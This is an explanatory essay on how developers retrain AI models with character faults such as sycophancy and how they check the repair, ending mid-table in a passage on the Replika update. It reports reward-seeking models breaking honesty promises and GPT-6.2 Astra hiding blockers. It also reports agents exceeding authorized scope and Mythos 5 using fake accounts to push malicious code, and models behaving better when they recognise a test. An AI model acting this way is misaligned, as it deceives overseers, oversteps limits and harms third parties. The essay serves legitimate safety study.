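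Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one training step makes each of them 10% more likely. The honest answers then become 2.5% less likely, since the probabilities must add up to one. The covariance between flattery and the relative change in probability is 0.2 × 1.10 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 22%. This can happen even if flattery isn't part of the reward, as long as answers with high scores also tend to flatter.

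Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint attributed to another person, and rewarded only correct answers. They trained three models at each of several levels of hint accuracy, from 10% to 90%, and then gave them wrong hints. The models trained on hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time rarely followed the wrong ones. But one of the three models trained at 50%, and two of the three at each of 75% and 90%, followed almost every wrong hint. A model trained without hints got 99% of the questions right, so the task could be learned without copying anyone.

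Chatbot users are also often right, so rewarding correct answers could teach a chatbot to defer to them. But copying a hint in arithmetic is very different from praising a bad business plan, and a larger model might rely less on the shortcut.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait:

r = r_task − λs

Here r_task is the ordinary reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.68 and a flattering one 0.72. If a classifier detected flattery perfectly, any λ above 0.04 would make the honest answer score higher. If it flags 70% of flattering answers and 5% of honest ones, λ must be above about 0.062 for honest answers to score higher on average. But flattering answers that the classifier misses still earn 0.72, more than any honest answer, so training may favor kinds of flattery that the classifier doesn't detect.

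In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger with penalties for cheating. They avoided it in small models by confining what the model learned from detected cheating to parameters that they removed after training.

### Persona vectors

A developer can remove mentions of goblins from training data with a word search, but no particular word marks flattery. A method Anthropic published in 2025 can find flattery from the model's internal activity. An automated pipeline takes the name of a trait and a short description, and writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. It then compares the model's average activations over its answers to each set, much as Lu and colleagues did to find their assistant axis.

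A persona vector tracks one trait, not the model's whole character. Anthropic's researchers focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also tried politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. When the researchers added the sycophancy vector to a model's activations, the model flattered the user, which shows that the vector influences behavior.

To screen data, the developer estimates how far each example would push the model along the vector. Anthropic tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the examples that scored highest for sycophancy became more sycophantic than models trained on random ones, even after another AI model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples looked harmless, and someone filtering the data by reading it would probably have kept them. They included requests for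 romantic or sexual roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector, and replies to vague questions, which encouraged hallucination.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much bad data a model can tolerate. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varied the share of bad ones, and counted malicious or illegal suggestions in its answers to unrelated questions. Such suggestions appeared when 25% of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% contained insecure code. At 5%, the test found none, so a developer who checked only the model's answers would have thought the data was safe. But an internal feature associated with toxic characters had already become more active.

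Persona vectors can also prevent a trait from forming during training. Anthropic did this by adding the trait's vector to the model's activations while it trained. Suppose a model's position on the sycophancy vector is 1, and the training answers would move it to 4. If the developer adds 3 during training, the model already matches the answers' level of sycophancy, so training does little to push its weights in that direction. When the developer stops adding the vector, the model's position is still about 1. In Anthropic's experiments, this method caused little or no loss on a standard test of general knowledge, unlike steering after training.

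Filtering post-training data does not remove the bad characters a model learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. Steering single internal features returned the models to nearly their original rates of bad behavior. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

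Persona vectors may also be less reliable when the model is playing a role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extracted vectors for the same traits under prompts that gave the model different personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, and so did its usefulness for monitoring and steering. A developer who extracted a vector from ChatGPT's default character might get poor readings under the Cynical setting, and would do better to extract a new vector for each personality.

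### Correcting by example

Training on good answers can reverse some faults quickly. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code from 6,000 examples and had become malicious on other subjects as well. When they trained it on secure code, its rate of malicious answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous reply, within 120 examples.

Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject mostly suppressed the malicious character but did less to correct the original habit of writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to normal even after five times as much training. Wang and colleagues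 warn that light retraining may not work on other kinds of misbehavior.

Their model had a fault that researchers had deliberately introduced. Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, has a fault closer to what a developer would face in practice. When users keep rejecting its answers, its replies become distressed and harshly self-critical, with lines such as "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem."

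Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, provoked frustration in models by giving them tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and replying, "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model scored the frustration in each answer from 0 to 10. With seven rejections in a row, over 70% of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma reached a score of 5 or more, compared with below 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's pretrained version was no more prone to frustration than those of Qwen and OLMo, but post-training increased the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

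To repair the fault, the researchers needed calm answers to train on, but Gemma rarely gave them. They added reassurance to the prompts, telling Gemma, for example, that it was "naturally calm and centered". This lowered average frustration from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of the answers still scored 5 or more, so a prompt alone was not a reliable fix. The researchers kept only the calmest conversations, deleted the reassurance, and trained Gemma on them so that it could learn to answer calmly without being told to.

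Researchers compared two ways of training Gemma to give calmer answers. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce good answers. Using it on 650 calm answers mixed with 500 ordinary examples did not reduce the frustration. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. With only 280 pairs, it reduced the share of highly frustrated answers from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but Gemma's answers to factual questions and questions of opinion also became calmer, and its scores on math, reasoning and emotional intelligence did not drop.

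The retraining was less effective once a breakdown had started. When the researchers had the retrained model continue a reply that already expressed despair, 38% of its continuations still expressed high frustration.

The researchers also considered whether they had merely taught Gemma to hide its frustration. This was probably not the case in Gemma, because signs of negative emotion in the network's middle layers fell along with the outward expression, even when the model was reading highly frustrated replies. They worry more about capable models, which might learn to suppress the expression and still act on whatever state had produced it. They would prefer developers to prevent such a fault in the original training.

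Fine-tuning on calm answers succeeded in another experiment. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports training a model on 6,000 of its own correct math solutions, rewritten in a calm tone, and on 1,500 episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error. This reduced the rise in frustration after rejection by 1.78 points. The larger dataset or the practice in fixing errors may explain the better result. Two other methods calmed the model just as much but made it worse at correcting errors, so a developer who measured only frustration would have had no reason to prefer any of the three.

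### Anthropic's work on personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a developer retraining a commercial model to correct a character fault. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier labeled roughly 38,000 of these (6%) as requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or how to approach a crush.

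A second classifier judged Claude's sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. In typical cases, Claude agreed that a user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

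Anthropic decided to work on relationships because that subject had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and 25% of those were sycophantic. Sycophantic conversations about relationships were therefore about 3% of all guidance conversations, and a third of all the sycophancy that Anthropic found.

The company then looked for what triggered the sycophancy. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

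Pushback can explain only a small part of the higher sycophancy in conversations about relationships. At those rates, raising the share of conversations with pushback from 15% to 21% would raise sycophancy by about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9), but the rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall average. Most of the difference must have come from something else, perhaps from Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel, which Anthropic also mentions.

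Anthropic collected ways users had pressured Claude into agreeing, such as criticizing its first assessment or giving it a flood of one-sided detail. It then created fictional conversations about relationships that used these patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic used this training for two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

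Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. Each new model received part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, and had to continue from there. This is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. Anthropic compares it to steering a ship that is already moving.

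Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Mythos Preview was also sycophantic less often than earlier models, and both new models improved when giving guidance on other subjects. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

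Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many other things change between one model and the next. Practice with relationship advice may have taught Claude to be franker in general, which would explain the improvement on other subjects, but so would an unrelated change that made the new models less sycophantic. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to train two copies of Opus 4.7 that differed only in whether their training included the relationship scenarios.

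The company also relied on Claude to find the fault, grade the training and judge the result, though staff checked a small number of the grades by hand. If all the copies of Claude miss the same subtle kind of flattery, it could go uncorrected through every stage.

Teaching a model to push back can also go too far. Anthropic had earlier run a similar test on its 4.5 models, using older conversations that it had not selected for bad replies. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Haiku did best because its training had emphasized pushback, but in testing this could feel excessive to users. Anthropic reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this is why it scored lower. Yet Opus 4.5 was far less sycophantic than its predecessor in simulated conversations that it handled from the beginning. Developers therefore have to decide how much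 pushback users should get, and how good the result looks can depend on the test.

### The wait for a corrected version

Retraining helps users only once they receive the new version, and the next model may already be in training by the time a developer understands a fault. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the cause of the goblins. In that situation, a developer can restart the affected stage of training, add a short correction at the end, or release the model with the fault and patch the prompt, as OpenAI did in Codex.

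A correction at the end of training may not take long to run. The successful experiments on GPT-4o and Gemma needed only a few hundred examples. Finding the cause, building suitable examples and checking for side effects take longer, but Anthropic's timing suggests that the whole process can be fairly quick. It sampled conversations from March and April 2026, and Opus 4.7 was already in use in April, so either the relationship scenarios were added late or Anthropic had noticed the pattern in older conversations.

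Leaving a fault for later is also risky, because a mild habit could become a strong one during a long run of reinforcement learning. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) and other recent work treat reinforcement learning as a way to strengthen good traits, but it can also strengthen bad ones. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simplified model of training to illustrate how habits that the reward ignores can grow, depending on how common they were at the start.

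### Stability and later correction

Developers want a model that users cannot easily talk out of its values. According to Samyani and Jozdien, OpenAI showed in 2026 that a model's behavior can be improved broadly by reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (readiness to accept correction from the people responsible for the model). Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with open models. GPT-OSS-20B behaved better in areas the training had not covered, and it became more resistant to prompts telling it to adopt a bad persona. The effects in other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough to improve newer models.

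This kind of robustness could make a later repair harder. A developer's emergency prompt and a user's attempt to corrupt the model both instruct it to depart from its trained character. If the model has learned to resist all such instructions, it will also resist the developer's prompt. Lambert's experiment showed how strongly trained personas can persist when someone tells the model to drop them. A developer could try to teach the model to resist users but obey the system prompt, but then the companies that build on the model could also override its character, because they write system prompts too.

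Retraining changes the weights directly, so it has a better chance of working on a stable character, but there is little evidence that it does. The malicious GPT-4o had acquired its character from 6,000 examples, so it is not surprising that a few more could reverse it. A small correction also worked on Gemma's distress, which came from Google's own post-training, but presumably nobody at Google had been trying to make that distress permanent.

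Researchers could test directly whether a robust character is harder to retrain by taking two copies of a model, training one to have such a character, and counting how many examples it takes to change the same trait in each. If the robust copy needed many more, developers would have to weigh its resistance to users' attempts to change it against the difficulty of fixing their own mistakes. Training for corrigibility might reduce this conflict, since a model that reliably accepts correction can be stable in other respects. In principle, a capable model could also behave as its trainers wish during retraining to keep its old character afterwards.

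### Training a model to please its grader

The grader that scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning may be a program, a person or another model. Training can teach the model the trait the developer wants, or it can teach the model to work out what the grader rewards and produce that.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through actions its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model can still behave well. For example, it may refrain from cheating on a programming task because it expects the grader to notice. Likewise, a model retrained against flattery might give frank answers only because it expects them to score well.

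A model that follows its developer and one that follows its grader can look identical during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developer, and the second if it follows its grader.

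Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

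The trend was similar for harmless matters of programming style, such as which quotation mark to use. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The training of o3 and Olmo 3 differs in so many ways that it is hard to guess why the results differ. The o3 results come from unfinished versions that were never released, and mostly from coding, where the model often gets clear clues about what is being graded. They show that reward training can produce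 a model that tries to please its grader, but not how often this happens in finished products.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as the training tasks become more varied, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a habit that suits one task earns nothing on the others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Like the work of Soubki and colleagues, it treats the spread of a trait as something developers can calculate during training. It aims to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can remove them.

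A developer who wants a model to stop flattering people in any setting will train it on many kinds of conversation. If the argument about variety is right, that variety could favor a model that tries to predict what the grader will reward. Adding more examples of flattery would not necessarily help, because a model that predicts this correctly will get full marks on those as well.

Højmark and colleagues also expect the problem to depend on the setting. A model might follow simple habits of satisfying users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning. Retraining on chat conversations could then correct the character that most users see but leave the model's conduct as a coding agent largely unchanged.

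## Checking that the correction worked

Steven Adler published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* on May 8, 2025, nine days after OpenAI finished rolling back GPT-4o. He had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether ChatGPT could persuade people to vote a certain way. He thought the company should have tested for sycophancy, but he also wondered what such tests would have shown.

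OpenAI could not easily answer him because it had no earlier sycophancy scores to compare with new ones. To measure the repair, it would have had to ask the March version, the April version and any later versions the same questions. Outsiders would struggle to do this now because the GPT-4o snapshots that business customers can still use date from 2024, before the faulty update.

### What an acceptance test should contain

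An acceptance test is a fixed set of checks that a repaired model must pass before it replaces the faulty one. The developer should choose the passing scores before seeing any results, because a good main score makes it easy to explain away a bad score on another check. Past failures suggest that the test should have seven parts.

| Test | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| The conversations that exposed the fault | A repair that does not work at all |
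| New conversations of the same kind | A model that has learned only the known examples |
| Cases that call for the opposite behavior | Overcorrection |
| Long conversations | A fault that returns under pressure |
| Agent tasks | A fault that survives when the model works with tools |
| Several languages | A repair that works mainly in English |
| Standard tests of ability | Lost skill |

The original conversations are the easiest test for the corrected model to pass, since the developer has probably looked at them throughout the repair. New test conversations should differ in wording as well as subject. According to Fortune (2025), a sycophantic model may give the same person different answers if they phrase a question slightly differently. The developer should also keep some conversations away from everyone working on the repair, so that nobody can tune the model to them.

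Long conversations need their own test because a small failure rate adds up. Suppose a repaired model abandons an honest answer 3% of the time when a user pushes back, and each attempt is independent. The model would keep its answer through one attempt in 97% of conversations, but through 20 attempts in only 54% (0.97²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has kept its answer may continue to do so, but a test made up of single questions would miss the problem either way.

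The test also has to use the settings that customers get. OpenAI stated in a disclaimer that its published scores for GPT-6 Astra were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result at any amount of reasoning (Fortune, 2026). Reporting scores this way is a poor check on a correction, because most users will not run the model at the setting that scored best, though it may be a fair way to advertise what the model can do. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI does not always properly explain how it ran its evaluations in the model's system card (the technical report published with it).

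### When a flatterer becomes contrary

Counting how often the model agrees with false claims can mislead a developer that wants less flattery. The figures below are invented to show how.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false claim | 30% | 10% |
| Rejects a true claim | 4% | 24% |
| Wrong overall, if half the claims are true | 17% | 17% |
| Wrong overall, if 80% of the claims are true | 9.2% | 21.2% |

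The sycophancy score in the first row improved by two thirds, but the repaired model makes as many mistakes as before on a test set split evenly between true and false claims. If users are right 80% of the time, it makes more than twice as many mistakes as before. A developer who reported only the sycophancy score would miss this and call the correction a success.

Psychologists separate the two changes with signal detection theory, which measures how well someone tells two things apart, independently of which answer they lean toward. The measure is:

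d′ = z(share of false claims rejected) − z(share of true claims rejected)

How well the model distinguishes true claims from false ones can be measured by d′, which is z(share of false claims rejected) − z(share of true claims rejected). The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Before the correction, the model rejected 70% of false claims and 4% of true ones, so d′ was 0.52 + 1.75, or about 2.3. Afterwards it rejected 90% and 24%, so d′ was 1.28 + 0.71, or about 2.0. The correction made the model readier to disagree but slightly worse at telling true from false.

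Some mistakes do more harm than others, so a developer might reasonably accept some extra doubt about true claims to stop a model from endorsing dangerous ones. To make that choice, the developer needs to know how often the model makes each kind of mistake.

For opinions and advice, where there may be no true answer, a developer can use matched pairs. The developer writes a sound business plan and a copy with one fatal flaw, then has the model assess each in a separate conversation. A sycophantic model will praise both plans, while an overly critical one will find fault with both. The developer wants the model to rate the sound plan much higher than the flawed one.

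### From flattery to coldness

OpenAI's models may have gone through something similar with warmth. Over about seven months in 2025, users went from the flattering GPT-4o to the less validating GPT-5, and then to GPT-5.1, which some found overfamiliar. OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 as part of an upgrade to "warmer, more capable models".

This sequence is consistent with overcorrection but does not prove it. OpenAI's choice of the word "warmer" suggests that it thought users wanted more warmth, but does not show how cold GPT-5 was. Complaints are also hard to interpret, because someone who misses a familiar model may call any replacement cold. A blind comparison would be better evidence. People would rate replies from both models separately for warmth, honesty and preaching, without knowing which model wrote them. Some prompts should share good news or good work, because a model that cannot congratulate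 anyone is also faulty.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results

OpenAI's latest models show why a developer should report such measures separately. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one of these omissions "blocker deception".

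The difference between these results matters a great deal to a customer, even though their average would suggest that little had changed. An agent that oversteps may do damage, and one that doesn't mention a missing file may hand over an incomplete report that looks complete.

Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions but, like the goblin patch, they apply only there.

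The coverage is less clear about the size of the problem. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report by The New Stack that the model is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that the headline gives no basis for comparison. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 20% to 40% would both fit that description.

The system card's overview compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra. Customers can learn from this comparison whether the new models are better than the version they had, but not how much of GPT-6.1's misbehavior OpenAI removed.

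Users also had a complaint that the alignment scores do not capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that feedback was mostly negative, and thinks the model has trouble working out what the user wanted. People who comment on a new model online are not a random sample, but Sam Altman gave their complaint some support when he conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

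### Two tests that disagree

A test that a developer writes after an incident may cover only that incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the task's intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

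The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the opposite ranking from its attack simulations in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Other language models simulated the whole setting, so nothing real was at risk, and AISI turned off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks.

Both results can be correct because the scenarios were different. A model may have learned to respect limits in the kind of task OpenAI used but not elsewhere. An acceptance test therefore needs new cases, preferably some written by people outside the company.

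Even in OpenAI's own scenarios, a model that scored 0% could still fail occasionally. If a model shows no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A clean result in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%, at which an agent would fail 30,000 times in every million tasks.

### Models that recognize a test

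A before-and-after comparison assumes that both versions treat the test the same way. The system card overview reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Such awareness can make a model look repaired when its ordinary behavior has not changed.

Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test. The measured rate of misbehavior is then:

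measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it recognizes the test and 20% when it doesn't. If the old version recognizes 10% of tests and the new version recognizes 70%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 18.2% to 7.4%. Misbehavior appears to have dropped by more than half, but people using either version would encounter it 20% of the time.

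Researchers can use the same formula to tell when awareness is too rare to matter. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that training OpenAI's o3 not to scheme (covertly pursue its own goals) raised its rate of test awareness from 2.3% to 4.5%. That increase can account for a fall of at most 2.2 percentage points in measured misbehavior. But researchers usually detect awareness from what a model writes, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra could also be aware of a test without writing so.

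The drop in GPT-6.2's improper actions may be partly a response to being tested. The rise in omitted obstacles seems harder to dismiss, because one would expect a model trying to behave well to report more honestly. But a model trying to please its grader might leave out an obstacle because it expects finished work to score better. In that case, awareness of the test could have caused some of the omissions, and the model might behave differently with an ordinary customer.

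Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and repeat the test. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion that a scenario was fake. The share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the features. Misaligned behavior rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Some of the good behavior therefore seems to have depended on recognizing the test, although suppressing features can also disturb a model in other ways.

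In October 2026, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The two organizations were investigating a cybersecurity exercise that AISI had given Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

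For a common fault such as flattery, a developer can avoid much of this problem by checking real use. It can release the repaired version to a small share of users, use a classifier to count flattering replies, and compare the rate with the one from its tests. A much higher rate among users would show that the tests are unreliable, probably because the model recognized them or because they were unlike real conversations.

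This does not work for rare and severe faults, because even one case among users is too many. For those, the developer depends on its tests, and a pass is informative only if a flawed model would probably fail. Suppose a sound model passes 95% of the time. If a flawed one passes 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 9.5. If the flawed one recognizes the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass multiplies them by less than 1.2. Apollo Research drew a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, saying in a passage quoted by Transformer that, given the model's awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way.

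Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It listed as a limitation that models' awareness of being evaluated might be more common than the company believed. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

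METR described its review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

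## When users want the old character back

Even when a repaired model passes its tests, some users may want the old one back. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on servers it controlled, so it could withdraw the model from ChatGPT at any time. It did so in August 2025, but by the next day users' protests had persuaded it to promise to bring the model back.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's release notes, which listed eight older models that would disappear as soon as an account received GPT-5. Old conversations would continue with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Business customers who used the API kept the old models.

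OpenAI wanted to simplify a confusing menu, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025). The change also removed GPT-4o's character, which OpenAI had reason to think was flawed. The company had acknowledged shortly before that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. On August 8 Sam Altman said that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and by August 12 it was available to all paying users. He promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. In a post reproduced in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), he said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work was a mistake.

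OpenAI retired GPT-4o for the final time on February 13, 2026. In its January 29 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since improved in these respects and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not give safety as a reason for the retirement.

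The 0.1% figure may understate how popular GPT-4o was with people who could still choose it. Only paying customers had that choice, and OpenAI did not say whether it had counted free users in the total.

Fifteen days was also short notice by OpenAI's standards. The company had announced GPT-5's retirement about three months ahead, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). OpenAI gave longer notice for two other models later in the year.

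| Model | Left ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, final retirement | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | February 13, 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4.5 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |

Unlike other users, customers on business and education plans could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

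### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user had a companion called Rui and did not accept that GPT-5 could play him: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai also found that people brought up users' rights in 52% of posts that called the change "forced" or used similar words, compared with 15% of posts with little or no mention of losing the choice of model. The way OpenAI made the change may have angered people as much as the change itself. But only 31 posts used such strong words, and people angry enough to write "forced" may be more likely to bring up rights anyway.

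In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the protest until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. About 1% asked for compensation or another remedy. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet had human readers check how it sorted the demands.

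Posting peaked around the final retirement even though OpenAI had given notice that time, so notice evidently did not stop the most committed users from protesting. Both studies collected posts through a protest hashtag, so they describe the protesters' reasons but not how many ChatGPT users shared them.

### Replika and the research on grief

Replika, Luka's AI companion app, had gone through a similar episode two years earlier. The companion can act as a friend, partner or spouse, and roughly half of users have a romantic relationship with it. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". On March 24, Luka let users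 go back to their original companions, but only if they had signed up before February 1.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used the episode to study how such changes affect people. They first surveyed 101 Replika users, who on average felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users imagined losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each, from 0 to 100. Replika averaged 64, a pet 75 and a favorite brand 47. The researchers recruited both groups from online communities for Replika fans, so casual users might give much lower ratings.

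They then analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), and posts containing the word "refund" from 3 to 321.

De Freitas and colleagues compared the shift with the same weeks of 2022 to rule out a seasonal pattern. The share of negative posts rose much more in 2023, with an effect size of d = 1.84. The measure d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here it compares days of posting, so it shows that the forum's mood changed sharply but not how badly an average user felt. The software that labeled the posts was also imperfect. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had marked as sad and found explicit sadness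 in 65, and 40 attributed the sadness to losing the companion.

An experiment gave better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested. Half of each group also read that they could return to the old version. The table shows their average mourning scores, again out of 100.

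| | No way back | Could return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
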